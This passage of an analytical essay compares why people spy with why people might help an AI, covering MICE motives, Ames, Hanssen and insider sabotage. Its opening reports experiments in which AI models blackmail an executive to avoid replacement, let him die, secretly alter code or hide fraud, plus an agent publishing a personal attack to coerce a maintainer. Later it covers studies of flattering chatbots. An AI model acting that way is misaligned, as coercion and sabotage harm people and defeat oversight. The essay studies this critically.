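The main criticism is that the scenario was artificial. NDTV notes that the models had only two options, and a real office assistant facing replacement could do many other things, such as appeal to another manager. In a further test, a model could cancel an emergency alert and leave the executive to die in an overheated server room. The rate of cancelling ranged from 7 per cent for GPT-4.5 Preview to 94 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, calls that scenario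 "particularly contrived". A set-up that steers models towards one harmful act can show that they are capable of it, but not how often they would do it in ordinary use.

The experiment is even weaker evidence about people, because Johnson is fictional and nobody learned whether a real executive would have given in. Claude's threat also had weaknesses. A model that has been shut down cannot send emails unless it has arranged them beforehand, and Johnson could have cancelled the 5 p.m. shutdown, warned his colleagues and rescheduled it. To keep running, the model would have needed him to comply every day from then on.

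Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has blackmailed anyone in this test. In a statement quoted in heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*, the company said the original cause of the blackmail was internet text "portraying AI as evil and self-preserving".

The research behind that statement is more careful. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted largely of ordinary conversations and did not prepare them for acting on their own. Claude treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave, an expectation it had most likely learned from science fiction. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

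The researchers then trained models on new stories about AIs that behave well, none of them specifically about blackmail. A large set of these stories, combined with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. This is good evidence that stories can change how a model behaves. It does not establish that *Tron* or its successors caused the original behaviour, because stories could correct a fault with another source.

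A perfect score on the test can also be misleading. Training models on thousands of similar dilemmas lowers the blackmail rate, but Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvement might not extend to different situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were trained on these dilemmas, so the clean results of later models are better evidence of a real change. But Anthropic had published the scenario by then, and newer models may recognise it.

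*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports new simulations on models from six developers. Some models secretly altered code, helped to hide fraud or falsely labelled another model's behaviour. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help its user blackmail a fellow board member into changing a vote. It was not acting to protect itself. The researchers deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, so they warn against using the failure rates to rank developers. Some models remarked that they might be in a test.

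Lynch and colleagues also describe an incident outside the laboratory. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected a code contribution from an AI agent known as MJ Rathbun. The agent responded by publishing an article attacking him personally, to force him to reverse the decision. This was a poor way to coerce him, because the agent inflicted the harm before making any demand. It could have offered to take the article down, but anyone could have copied it by then, so the maintainer had little left to gain by giving in.

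## Ego, recognition and excitement

Praise is less risky for a recruiter than a threat, because someone who turns it down has nothing to report. It can appeal to several wishes that MICE groups under ego. A vain person wants to keep believing they are cleverer or more important than the people around them. Someone who wants recognition needs it from another person, such as a boss or a foreign officer. Some people want relief from a sense that they have failed, and others enjoy danger and secrecy for their own sake.

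The American data include counts for recognition and thrills but not for ego. Herbig prefers "recognition" to "ego" because it better describes recent spies who wanted a better job or more influence.

| Part of ego | Where it appears in the American data | A spy who seems to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Vanity | Probably under recognition, if a coder notices it | Robert Hanssen |
| Recognition | Recognition or ego | John Kiriakou |
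| Relief from failure | No category; often recorded as money | Aldrich Ames |
| Thrill | Thrills | William Kampiles |

The categories have also changed. In 1992, according to Charney and Irvin, the same research centre counted thrills and self-importance as one category. Combined again, they would cover between 18 and 23 of the 67 spies who began after 1990, depending on how many had both motives.

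### What $50,000 meant to Ames

Ames gave several accounts of why he first went to the Soviets in 1985. The day before his sentencing, he told a reporter that he'd had "financial troubles, immediate and continuing", according to NPR's *CIA turncoat Aldrich Ames, who sold U.S. secrets to the Soviets, dies* (2026). In Deseret News' *Ames doubts secrets he sold hurt the U.S* (1994), he blames "greed, weakness (and) fear". He added only in a later interview that the money had shown he was not a failure.

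One careful coder would record money as Ames's primary motive. His divorce had left him in debt, he had new bills after his future wife Rosario moved in, and he asked for a specific sum. If somebody had paid his debts that spring, he probably wouldn't have gone to the embassy. A promotion without a pay rise wouldn't have cleared the debts. Money is therefore the primary motive under the rule used here. Pete Earley, who interviewed Ames for a biography, reached the same conclusion, according to Deseret News' *Ex-CIA agent betrayed 25 U.S. spies, book says*.

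Another coder could argue that the debts mattered so much because Ames took them as proof that he had failed. Many CIA officers get divorced and owe money without selling secrets. His later spending supports this view. CBS News' *Aldrich Ames, CIA officer convicted of spying for Russia, dies* describes a lavish lifestyle, which he explained to colleagues by saying that Rosario came from a wealthy family. A trained officer who only wanted to clear his debts had good reason to live modestly. This coder would call the motive mixed, because the need for cash and the sense of failure were both necessary.

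Money is still the better coding for the first sale, because the evidence for it dates from the time of the sale and the remark about failure came later. But the second coder's argument could apply to many other people recorded as spying for money. Recoding Ames alone would reduce the money cases in the 1980s cohort from 47 to 46. Nobody can say how many others would also be recoded, because court files seldom record what a debt meant to the debtor.

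Aldrich Ames's first sale of secrets to the KGB is easier to explain than his decision to continue. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Aldrich Ames*, he attributes the first sale to "greed and folly", though he says that years of growing doubt about the CIA's politics and the value of its spying on the Soviet Union made it easier to act. He thought of the sale as a scam because he was giving the KGB the names of double agents it had itself sent to the CIA. Other accounts say that the first names included KGB officers who were really working for the FBI, which would have made the sale far more harmful.

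In an interview, Ames says he could have stopped after the first $50,000, and that the KGB would not have blackmailed him. But once he had the money, he felt he had cut himself off from his own side. He then offered the KGB what he calls "a change of loyalties", more personal than political, and gave it the names of the CIA's real sources.

Ames and Cherkashin give contradictory accounts of how Ames handed over the names. Cherkashin says Ames wrote them on a notepad after a conversation about his safety. Ames says he compiled a list and delivered it with documents, and that he had no personal meeting at which to discuss what would happen to the people named until he visited Bogotá that winter. Cherkashin's version makes him look like a skilled handler, while Ames's presents a sale as a personal crisis. What kept Ames spying would be coded as fear of exposure on Cherkashin's account and as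 a wish to belong somewhere on Ames's. Money could have mattered in either case, because Ames had just received $50,000 for a few names and could expect more for a longer list.

### Charney's theory of failure

David Charney, a psychiatrist, thinks a sense of failure explains why most insider spies betray their employers, whatever motive they give. *True Psychology of the Insider Spy* (Charney, 2010) bases this claim mainly on three men: the FBI agents Robert Hanssen and Earl Pitts, and Brian Regan, who worked in satellite intelligence. Charney consulted for their defence teams and could visit each man for up to two hours a week over a year.

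Charney traces the decision to spy to "an intolerable sense of personal failure, as privately defined by that person". Most people who feel this way drink, have affairs or leave their jobs instead, he says in CBS News' *Insider threat expert David Charney on why people spy*. An intelligence employee can also take secrets from the colleagues who seem to look down on him, which brings in money and lets him feel cleverer than them. Charney finds that the relief soon gives way to regret. By then the spy feels trapped, because continuing is frightening and confessing means prison.

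Three cases can show that this happens, but not that it is usual. If only 37 per cent of all spies felt like failures, all three spies in a random sample would feel that way about one time in 20, as Charney's three did. His three were also far from a random sample. All were men who had been caught and who wanted money. When Charney met them, they were facing long sentences and really had failed, which may have changed how they remembered their earlier lives.

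Charney argues that the men were more open with him because he worked for the defence. His role also gave them a reason to present themselves sympathetically. He also studied most other known American cases, but from public sources and with the patterns from his interviews in mind. The theory is hard to disprove, because a successful officer can still count as a failure by his own private standard. To test it, researchers would need to ask loyal employees with similar setbacks the same questions.

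Ames's case is some of the better evidence for the theory. He was not one of the three, and his remark about failure was in print by 1997, long before Charney published his article. But Charney may have known of the remark, so it is not an independent test of the theory.

### Personality, crisis and opportunity

In *The Psychology of Espionage* (2017), a study published by the CIA with the same title as Charney and Irvin's article, Ursula Wilder argues that self-interested spying requires a personality problem, a personal crisis and an easy opportunity. The personality problems are psychopathy, narcissism, immaturity or a mixture of these. She treats a sense of failure as one of several kinds of crisis. Her evidence comes from case studies and from Project Slammer, a government programme whose researchers interviewed more than 40 imprisoned spies.

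William Kampiles is her example of immaturity. He joined the CIA in 1977 at 22, after it had rejected him for case officer training, and thought his desk job was beneath him. He smuggled out a secret satellite manual, resigned, and sold the manual to the Soviets in Athens for $3,000. He then told a former colleague about his Soviet contacts, hoping the CIA would be impressed and use him as a double agent. This disclosure led to his arrest and a 40-year sentence. Kampiles told the FBI that his reasons were money, glamour, excitement and danger "all that together". If he had wanted only money, he could have sold the manual without telling anyone.

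Vanity is clearer in Hanssen and in Jim Nicholson, a CIA officer who spied for Russia from 1994. Hanssen read the files of Russian agents, found their methods amateurish and wondered if he could do better. Nicholson was ashamed of having no savings, and after Ames's arrest he decided he could do what Ames had done without getting caught.

Wilder accepts that her profile cannot pick out spies in advance. More than 1.2 million Americans held top secret clearances in 2015. If 1 per cent of them had the personality and the crisis she describes, that would be about 12,000 people. The FBI arrested 12 spies in 1984, an unusually high number. Even if 12 spies a year came from that group, they would be only one in 1,000 of its members. The 1 per cent is invented, but at any realistic figure, almost everyone who fits the description stays loyal.

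### Baltar, Gragg and Mahoney

Gaius Baltar, a celebrated scientist in *Battlestar Galactica*, gives his lover access to his government's defence network. He believes she works for a company that wants an advantage in bidding for a contract. She is a Cylon, one of the machines that are about to attack, and she has helped him write a navigation program for which he takes the credit. The Cylons use her access to disable the fleet. His motive is coded here as mixed because he wants to please her and enjoys the reputation her work brings him. He would probably not have given the same access to a colleague who offered only romance or only help with his reputation.

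Afterwards Baltar hides what he did. He is protecting his standing as the survivors' leading scientist, but he could also be executed for treason, so vanity and fear are hard to separate. Fear is clearly the stronger motive when his own test shows that a pilot is a Cylon and he conceals the result because he is afraid of her.

Brian Gragg, the hacker in *Daemon*, helps the Daemon primarily out of ego. He mostly wants recognition, though the thrill also attracts him. He finds a hidden clue in an online war game, follows it to a real building and survives a dangerous test of his skills. The Daemon then gives him a rank in its organisation and powers that include control of driverless vehicles. He knows he is serving a dead designer's program. He was already a criminal and could make money elsewhere, but nobody else was offering him this kind of status.

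Claire Mahoney, a gifted student in *Person of Interest*, follows a trail of difficult puzzles around New York without knowing that Samaritan, the surveillance AI, set them to find recruits. Harold Finch, who built the rival Machine, warns her to stop, but she continues even after armed men come after her. In a later episode she works for Samaritan knowingly and tries to win Finch over. Her motive is coded as ego because Samaritan tells her, through the puzzles, that she is one of the few people able to finish them. This coding is less certain than Gragg's because she may simply be curious, and MICE has no category for curiosity.

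Samaritan and the Daemon both make recognition hard to earn. Mahoney and Gragg believe the praise because they have passed a test most people would fail.

### How recruiters flatter

A recruiter can make praise believable by asking for something only an expert could supply. James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer, was trying to start a consulting business in Louisiana when Tai Shen Kuo suggested that he write opinion papers for a friend in Hong Kong. Herbig reports that Fondren wrote 30 of them between 1997 and 2008, at $800 to $1,500 each, and that Kuo remained his only client. Fondren returned to a government job in 2001, and some of the later papers contained secret material. Herbig thinks his motive was money, perhaps mixed with recognition. Each payment gave him both, since it also showed that somebody valued his opinion.

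Jeffrey Carney, a young US Air Force linguist in West Berlin, felt that his family, friends and supervisors had all let him down. One night in 1983, he read in a bar about a Taiwanese pilot who had defected to China and received a parade, and he crossed into East Berlin to defect as well. East German intelligence officers made him sound important when they asked him to return to his base as a spy, telling him that he could do a great deal for peace there but little as one more resident of East Germany.

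Who gives the praise also matters. Wilder writes that narcissists are easy to manipulate if they want the manipulator's approval, but can be indifferent to anyone they consider beneath them. A vain engineer who thinks of an AI as a tool might not care what it says about his work.

### How much chatbots flatter

AI developers have already produced flattering systems by accident. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. The company later explained that it had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, and that users sometimes prefer agreement.

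Myra Cheng and colleagues measured sycophancy in 11 AI models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). The models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human respondents did. The researchers also used posts from a Reddit forum in which people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. They chose posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of them.

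They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, about 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or one willing to disagree. Those who used the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted it more and were about 13 per cent more willing to use it again. Participants gave these ratings straight after one conversation, so the study can't show how long the effects last or whether anyone failed to apologise.

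Steve Rathje and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025), ran three experiments on political conversations, with 3,285 participants. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, and led them to rate themselves further above average on qualities such as intelligence. Participants tended to see the agreeable chatbot as unbiased. Validation mainly affected how much they enjoyed the conversation, while one-sided facts did more to change their views. Flattery may therefore bring people back to a chatbot even if something else persuades them.

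Flattery can also reduce trust. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), a study of 224 people, Yuan Sun and Ting Wang varied how friendly a chatbot was and how readily it agreed with users. Agreement made a cool chatbot seem more genuine and increased people's trust in it, but it made a warm chatbot seem less genuine and reduced their trust. A human recruiter who overdoes the compliments has the same problem.

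All these experiments measured opinions, trust or intentions, and none asked participants to betray anyone. Refusing to apologise after a quarrel carries little risk and needs no secrecy, whereas Carney had to steal documents, hide the theft from his colleagues and risk prison. Recognition was also hardly ever the main motive in the American record, which suggests that it is seldom enough on its own. An experiment closer to spying would have a chatbot ask people to pass on something a friend had told them in confidence, and compare the answers of those it flattered with the answers of those it didn't.

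## Grievance and attachment, two motives outside the four

Brian Gragg and Claire Mahoney accept a machine's praise because it seems qualified to judge them, and praise from another qualified judge would probably have worked as well. Resentment and affection are harder to transfer because they are directed at a particular person or organization. A grievance is usually against an employer or a boss, and an attachment is to someone such as a lover, a parent or a handler. MICE has no letter for either, although one or the other was the main motive for 46 of the 209 spies in Herbig's data.

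Burkett treats revenge as part of ego. Injured pride is often behind a grudge, but revenge and ego lead people to act differently. A better job may satisfy someone who wants recognition, while someone with a grudge may care more about making the boss suffer, and may lose interest once that has happened. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) mentions a person who began taking material from the US Defense Department for revenge and, after getting enough revenge, continued for money.

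Affection is also tied to a particular person, so someone who spies to help a husband has no reason to do it for a stranger. A vain spy, by contrast, can change handlers if the new one flatters equally well.

CIA staff seem to have taken both motives seriously. After the arrest of Aldrich Ames, the agency asked 1,790 randomly chosen employees what puts a person at risk of spying. Wilder (2017) reports in *Why Spy Now?* that the highest-ranked factors were anger leading to a need for revenge, loneliness, frustrated ambition and a lack of recognition. Drug abuse and illicit sex came next, with the stress of debt lower still. Few of these employees can have known a spy well, so the survey is better evidence of what they believed than of why people spy.

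### Revenge among insiders

Sabotage by insiders is the clearest evidence that grievance is a separate motive. Between 2004 and 2008, the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University published four studies of employees and contractors who misused their access to computer systems. The researchers used police reports, court records and news articles, and interviewed investigators, employers and a few of the insiders.

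*Insider Threat Study* (Kowalski, Conway and colleagues, 2008) examined 36 government-sector incidents involving 38 people. Money motivated 54 per cent of the people, all of whom committed fraud, several by selling driving licences to people who did not qualify. Revenge motivated 24 per cent, who damaged systems, stole confidential information or did both. Another 14 per cent acted on a specific grievance. The figures for revenge fit nine people, eight of whom committed sabotage. Only 12 incidents involved sabotage, so revenge seems to account for about two-thirds of those 12.

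In their 2004 study of banking and finance, Marisa Randazzo and colleagues found that 81 per cent of insiders wanted money and 23 per cent wanted revenge. Michelle Keeney and colleagues, in a 2005 study of sabotage alone, found that revenge played at least some part in 84 per cent of cases. The table compares these results with those of Jaros and colleagues.

| Insiders studied | Number | What they did | Acted at least partly from revenge |
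|---|---|---|---|
| Banking and finance | 26 people | Mostly fraud | 23% |
| Government | 38 people | Mostly fraud | 24% |
| Saboteurs in any sector | 49 incidents | Sabotage | 84% |
| Defense Department | 79 people with a known motive | Removed documents or data | 16% |

Keeney and colleagues chose their cases for the sabotage, so the 84 per cent does not show that most disloyal employees want revenge. Some of the same government cases may also appear in both studies. The Secret Service investigates financial crime, so its files probably contain too much fraud, which would make revenge look rarer than it is in the other samples. But the contrast between fraud and sabotage is large and easy to explain. Wrecking an employer's database normally earns nothing, unlike fraud, so few people would do it unless they were angry.

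Anger is the first motive to suspect when an employee commits sabotage, but payment is more likely when the saboteur is a stranger. The people who set fires for Russia, for example, had no connection with their targets and mostly did it for money.

Jaros and colleagues studied 83 people who had taken material from the Defense Department without permission and been convicted by the end of 2017. Many of them must also be in Herbig's data, since both studies came from the same research centre. Money was a motive for 40 of the 79 whose motives are known, ideology for 25, and revenge and career ambition for 13 each. Twenty had a setback at work that contributed to their decision, such as a demotion, a revoked clearance or a refused request for leave. Revenge is not recorded as a motive for at least seven of these twenty, so a setback alone is not enough to code someone as aggrieved.

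Employers and investigators may also use the label too readily. Security Magazine points out that blaming a disgruntled employee is simple and may do less damage to a company's reputation than other explanations. It also says such cases are easier to discover because there are often warning signs. In 79 per cent of cases in the government study, though, there was no sign that other people had seen the insider as disgruntled. Some of those who acted from revenge or a grievance must have hidden it well. Wilder describes lasting rage over a slight as a crisis that can be invisible to everyone else.

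An aggrieved insider usually cares more about whom he hurts than about who receives the secrets. Steven Davis, who worked for a subcontractor of Gillette, was angry with his boss and tried to pass the secrets of a new razor to Gillette's competitors. He does not seem to have been particularly loyal to them. An AI looking for help from someone like him would not need to be likeable or generous, as long as it offered to hurt the right company.

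More recent figures on motive are hard to find. The Ponemon Institute, which surveys companies about the cost of insider incidents, separated careless employees from malicious ones in its 2025 report but did not separate greed from revenge. Individual cases still fit the older pattern. In August 2025, an American court sentenced Davis Lu, a software developer, to four years in prison. After losing some of his responsibilities in a reorganisation, he had planted code that would lock everyone out if his employer disabled his account. When it did, thousands of employees around the world could not log in.

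### What Cypher asks for

Cypher, a crewman on a rebel ship in *The Matrix*, can look greedy, vain or aggrieved depending on what one asks about him. Over a steak in the simulated world, he makes a deal with Smith, one of the AI agents that police it. Cypher will hand over his captain, Morpheus, who knows the access codes to the last human city. In return, the machines will put Cypher back into the simulation with no memory of leaving. He wants to be rich and "someone important, like an actor".

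The machines offer Cypher wealth and status, which are money and ego. He also wants to get away from the cold, the bad food and nine years of war, and he blames Morpheus. He tells Trinity, another member of the crew, that Morpheus tricked them into leaving the simulation and that he is sick of taking Morpheus's orders.

Under the coding rule, Cypher's motive is the inducement he would not have helped without. He would probably have accepted the deal without the riches and fame, because he tells Trinity that he would choose the simulation over obeying Morpheus and doesn't mention being rich. Fame is also an odd reward for a vain man who will not remember how he got it. He would still have been cold, badly fed and at war if he had no grievance, but he would have had little reason to make a deal that didn't return him to the simulation. If he had only wanted to be rid of Morpheus, he could presumably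 have asked to join another ship.

Cypher's primary motive is therefore escape. Burkett counts a way out of a bad place as part of the money motive, so Cypher is coded under money, like Charles Mosely, whose reward in *Daemon* is release from prison. This stretches the meaning of "money" a long way. Another coder could reasonably call Cypher's motive mixed, because he thinks he would never have needed to escape if Morpheus had told him the truth.

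Grievance explains how Cypher betrays the crew better than it explains why he decides to. He has to take control of the ship, so shooting the two crewmen on board with him is part of the plan. But he then keeps Trinity on the telephone to complain about Morpheus while he kills her friends one at a time, which gives one of the wounded crewmen time to get up and kill him. Cypher knows whom he is serving, but his hatred of Morpheus makes him less useful to them.

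### Hanssen's letters to his handlers

Robert Hanssen had obvious reasons to spy for Moscow in money and ego, but his letters suggest that by the end he also wanted affection from the Russians. He was vain about his skill. According to *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant and Search Warrants*, by his FBI colleague Stefan Pluta, he received more than $600,000 in cash and diamonds and handed over more than 6,000 pages of documents.

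Hanssen's handlers had told him that another $800,000 was waiting for him in Moscow. The *Hanssen affidavit* quotes his reply of June 2000 that the money was not really put away "except in some vague accounting sense". He told them never to patronise him like that, then said they were easily forgiven. He kept spying although he did not believe that this money, which should have been his largest payment, had really been set aside.

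Three months earlier, after a long gap in contact, he had written, "I hate silence". He called himself "insanely loyal" and begged the Russians at least to say goodbye after "a long and lonely time". In November he complained again that they had not answered his signal. Herbig compares this letter to the words of a lover who fears rejection. The Los Angeles Times article *Spy Suspect* describes him searching a dark park with a penlight for a signal that wasn't there, waving his arms and apparently shouting at the sky.

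The Russians had encouraged the bond. They addressed him as "Dear friend", admired his humour and his "sharp-as-a-razor mind", and promised to put his safety before their own wish for information. They didn't know who he was. Time's *The FBI Spy* reports that he never told them and refused requests to meet. He became attached to people he knew mainly through text, since apart from two telephone calls the relationship seems to have consisted almost entirely of letters, computer disks and packages hidden in parks.

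Hanssen may also have had less sentimental reasons for writing the letters. Silence could mean that his handler had fallen under suspicion or changed sides, and either would put Hanssen in danger. He mentioned in November that American law now allowed the death penalty for what he was doing. He also wanted faster replies, and a declaration of loyalty might get them.

Hanssen was also not always truthful. In the March letter he claimed to have chosen this course at 14, after reading Kim Philby's book, but he turned 14 in 1958 and Philby's memoir came out in 1968. The letters are better evidence of how he wanted his handlers to see him than of how he felt. Attachment is a plausible reason he kept spying in the last years, but nothing in the letters shows that it made him start.

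Other spies helped someone they were already attached to. Herbig names Rosario Ames, Virginia Baynes and Marjorie Mascheroni as women who helped a husband or lover. Nathaniel Nicholson helped his father Jim, a former CIA officer already in prison for spying for Russia. Donald Keyser, a State Department official, thought he was helping his lover with her graduate research, but she was also working for a foreign intelligence service.

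The son in the Nicholson case was helping Russia, but Russia could hardly have recruited him without his father. In cases like this, a recruiter can use an existing bond instead of having to win anyone's affection. Affection for one person can also lead someone to help another, as when a loyal son carries messages for an intelligence service he cares nothing about.

Jaros and colleagues count nine people motivated by ingratiation, and two who wanted to please an intimate partner sent, or seemingly sent, by a foreign service to seduce them. They count blackmail separately, which supports treating affection and fear as different motives. But they define ingratiation partly as a wish to influence or control someone by becoming more likeable, which a person could want without feeling any affection. Fewer than 11 of the 79 people may therefore have been attached to anybody.

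Grievance and attachment can also occur together. Caryn Camp was unhappy at Idexx Laboratories, which makes animal vaccines, when she met Stephen Martin on the internet. She sent him the company's secrets and hoped for a job at his firm. She also said she had fallen in love with him. An analyst using MICE would class her case as money or ego because she hoped for a job. That leaves out her dislike of her employer and her wish to please Martin, which together explain why she gave him Idexx's secrets.

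### Burkett's six principles

In such cases, Burkett would instead ask how the recruiter influenced the person. RASCLS stands for six principles he takes from the psychologist Robert Cialdini: reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment and consistency, liking, and social proof.

Reciprocation is the feeling that one ought to repay a favour. An officer who has helped someone with a visa has a reason to meet again and can later ask for something in return. An apparent concession can have the same effect as a favour. A Boy Scout once offered Cialdini a circus ticket for five dollars, then a chocolate bar for one dollar instead. Cialdini bought two bars, although he says he doesn't like chocolate. An officer can likewise ask for something difficult and then settle for the easier thing he wanted all along.

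People also tend to comply with authority. Most CIA cover stories present the officer as an official or a successful businessperson, and the OSS told its recruiters to give the impression of a powerful organisation. After recruitment, the officer's authority comes mainly from knowing more about the operation and its dangers than the agent does.

Scarcity makes an opportunity seem more valuable. A recruiter can tell someone who has complained about a government for years that the chance to act will soon be gone, or that the recruiter's superiors will end the relationship unless they see proof that it is useful. Either claim leaves the person less time to reconsider.

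The principle of commitment and consistency is that people try to act in line with what they have already said or done. During the Korean War, Chinese interrogators persuaded some American prisoners to admit that life in the United States was not perfect, then to write the criticism down, expand on it and defend it. Some prisoners later confessed to war crimes they had not committed, and believed the confessions for a time. A recruiter's first request for an office telephone directory works in a similar way. Someone who has handed it over can refuse to hand over the next document only by admitting that the first was a mistake.

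Liking depends partly on similarity, so officers look for hobbies, family circumstances or opinions they share with the agent. They also use flattery. Burkett wants the agent to believe that the officer is one of the few people, perhaps the only one, who truly understands them.

Social proof is the habit of judging what is right or safe by watching others. Agents can't watch one another, so the officer has to tell them about people who made the same choice, or mention that other agents have brought documents out in a certain way.

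Burkett applies the principles to Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who spied for the CIA in the 1950s. In MICE terms, Popov spied because he needed money to keep both a wife and a mistress. Burkett adds that Popov's case officer, George Kisevalter, strongly reminded Popov of his older brother, who had opposed the Soviet regime. Kisevalter also helped Popov look competent at work and encouraged his belief that the state had betrayed the Russian peasants.

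This is a much better account of Popov, but much of the improvement comes from knowing that he cared about his brother, his standing at work and the peasants. The principle of liking explains how Kisevalter gained Popov's trust, but not why a likeness to his brother mattered so much to Popov, or why another officer with a likeable handler would have stayed loyal.

The six principles are supposed to work on almost anyone, so, like debt, they can't explain why only a few people become spies. Tai Shen Kuo's dinners and trips probably made Gregg Bergersen feel that he owed a favour, but many people accept dinners without handing over classified reports. Burkett says that decades of experiments support the model, but his main example tested whether people would agree to a smaller request after hearing a larger one, which is very different from agreeing to spy.

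RASCLS therefore usefully supplements MICE but does not replace it. An officer may reasonably prefer RASCLS because it helps in planning the next meeting. A researcher still has to record what the agent wanted, and needs grievance and attachment as well as the original four motives.

### Caleb Smith and Cameron Walker

Ava uses several of these principles on Caleb Smith in *Ex Machina*. She asks about his life and tells him about her own, which invites him to confide in return. She shows an interest in him and dresses up for him. During power cuts, when the cameras are off, she warns him not to trust Nathan, his employer and her maker. Nathan then tells Caleb that the next version of Ava will replace her and that her memories will be erased, which leaves Caleb little time to save her.

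All this describes Ava's method but doesn't explain why Caleb helps her. Love or pity for her would count as attachment, pride in being her confidant as ego, and a belief that nobody has the right to lock her up as ideology. The evidence for ideology is mixed. Caleb watches recordings of earlier machines in captivity, one of which batters at a door until its arms break, and these give him reason to think it wrong to lock Ava up. But he also discovers that Nathan's servant, Kyoko, is a machine, and he plans to leave with Ava without making any plan to free Kyoko.

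Caleb's primary motive is coded as attachment, because he probably would not have taken the same risk for a machine he had no feelings for. Nathan apparently agrees. He says he chose Caleb partly because Caleb had no family or girlfriend, and admits basing Ava's face on Caleb's pornography searches. Grievance is at most secondary, because although Nathan has lied to Caleb from the start, Caleb changes the security system before he hears the worst of it.

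In *Ex Machina*, Caleb knows that Ava is an AI and what she wants to escape from, but he is badly wrong about her feelings, and she leaves him locked in the house. In *Battlestar Galactica*, Gaius Baltar also wants to please his lover, but he doesn't know that she is a machine.

Cameron Walker, in the *Black Mirror* episode "Plaything" (2025), knows much more about the beings he helps, and has known them for 40 years. In 1994 he is a shy young computer game reviewer who steals a copy of *Thronglets*, a game whose designer says its small digital creatures are alive. Cameron cares for them and, after taking LSD, comes to believe he understands their language. When an acquaintance tortures and kills some of them for fun, Cameron kills him, then spends decades buying and building more powerful computers for them to live in.

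In 2034 Cameron gets himself arrested on purpose. At the police station he draws a symbol and holds it up to a camera, which gives the creatures a way into the state's central computer. They send a signal through the country's devices, and people collapse. Cameron expects the signal to join human minds with the creatures' minds and end conflict.

By then he has an ideology, since he thinks people are too violent to be left as they are. But he stole, killed and built for the creatures long before he had any plan to change humanity, so his primary motive is attachment. The belief may have been necessary for the final act, because someone could love the creatures without wanting to give them power over everyone else. He knows he is working for an AI, but it is less clear whether he knows what his help is for, because the episode ends before anyone wakes up.

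Both characters are lonely, and CIA employees ranked loneliness among the highest risks. Their loneliness makes the plots believable, but loneliness, like Wilder's personality profile, fits far too many loyal people to identify a future helper.

### Attachment to chatbots

Real people have also become attached to AI systems, though they have done far less about it than Caleb or Cameron. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. That would be about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users the company then claimed. OpenAI based the estimate on its own analysis of conversations and warned that such rare cases are hard to measure.

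*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Cathy Fang and colleagues, describes a four-week study of 981 people using ChatGPT. Those who chose to use it more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people at the end. The researchers could not tell how much of the loneliness the use caused, because lonely people may use chatbots more. Wilder, writing before such chatbots existed, warned that people who find life online more rewarding than anything else are easier to draw into spying, but she also noted that an online companion can relieve loneliness and steer someone away from trouble.

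The best evidence of what attached users will do comes from the withdrawal of GPT-4o, the same model that OpenAI earlier had to make less flattering. When the company released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend or partner, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. The company retired it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. People posted under the slogan "keep4o", signed petitions and cancelled subscriptions. Some tried to recreate their companion with another model.

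These actions were open and lawful, and none of them makes a person a collaborator. The protesters wanted a company to keep offering a product, a request that does little harm to anyone else. No user is known to have broken into OpenAI's systems or stolen the model to save it, but few could have, so their restraint is less informative than it looks. An OpenAI engineer with the same feelings and access to the model would be a better comparison with Caleb.

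Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts about the first withdrawal of GPT-4o and found that some people relied on the model for their work, while others had a strong personal bond with it. Lai concluded that taking away the choice of model had turned private complaints into a collective protest. Whether these users were attached to GPT-4o as a tool or as a companion, losing it gave them a grievance against OpenAI.

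In rare cases such attachment has ended in violence. The New York Times reported in June 2025 on a Florida man with a history of serious mental illness who had come to love Juliet, a ChatGPT persona. He became convinced that OpenAI had killed her and talked of revenge on its executives. After he hit his father, the police came, and they shot him dead when he ran at them with a knife. The case shows how intense such an attachment can be, but the man was not carrying out an AI's plan, and his illness makes the case a poor guide to other users.

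The protests support the idea that people become attached to a particular AI. GPT-5 came from the same company as the model it replaced, had the same brand name and could do most of the same work, but many users refused to accept it as a substitute.

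## Which motives fiction shows too often or too seldom

The characters discussed so far were each chosen to illustrate a motive, so they cannot be used to judge which motives are most common in fiction. Four help an AI mainly for money (Charles Mosely, Caleb Nichols, Case and Cypher) and four mainly under coercion (Ed Dillinger, Jerry Shaw, Rachel Holloman and Charles Forbin), but those equal numbers reflect only the search for examples. A fairer count needs a list that somebody else made for another purpose.

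### Forty works and thirteen helpers

One such list is an online encyclopedia's article on AI takeovers in popular culture. Its volunteer editors trace the theme from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) to the film *The Electric State* (2025). The chronological part covers 40 works, counting each series as one, Isaac Asimov's stories as one, and remakes separately. *Ex Machina* is not among them because the article mentions it only in a general discussion of AI films.

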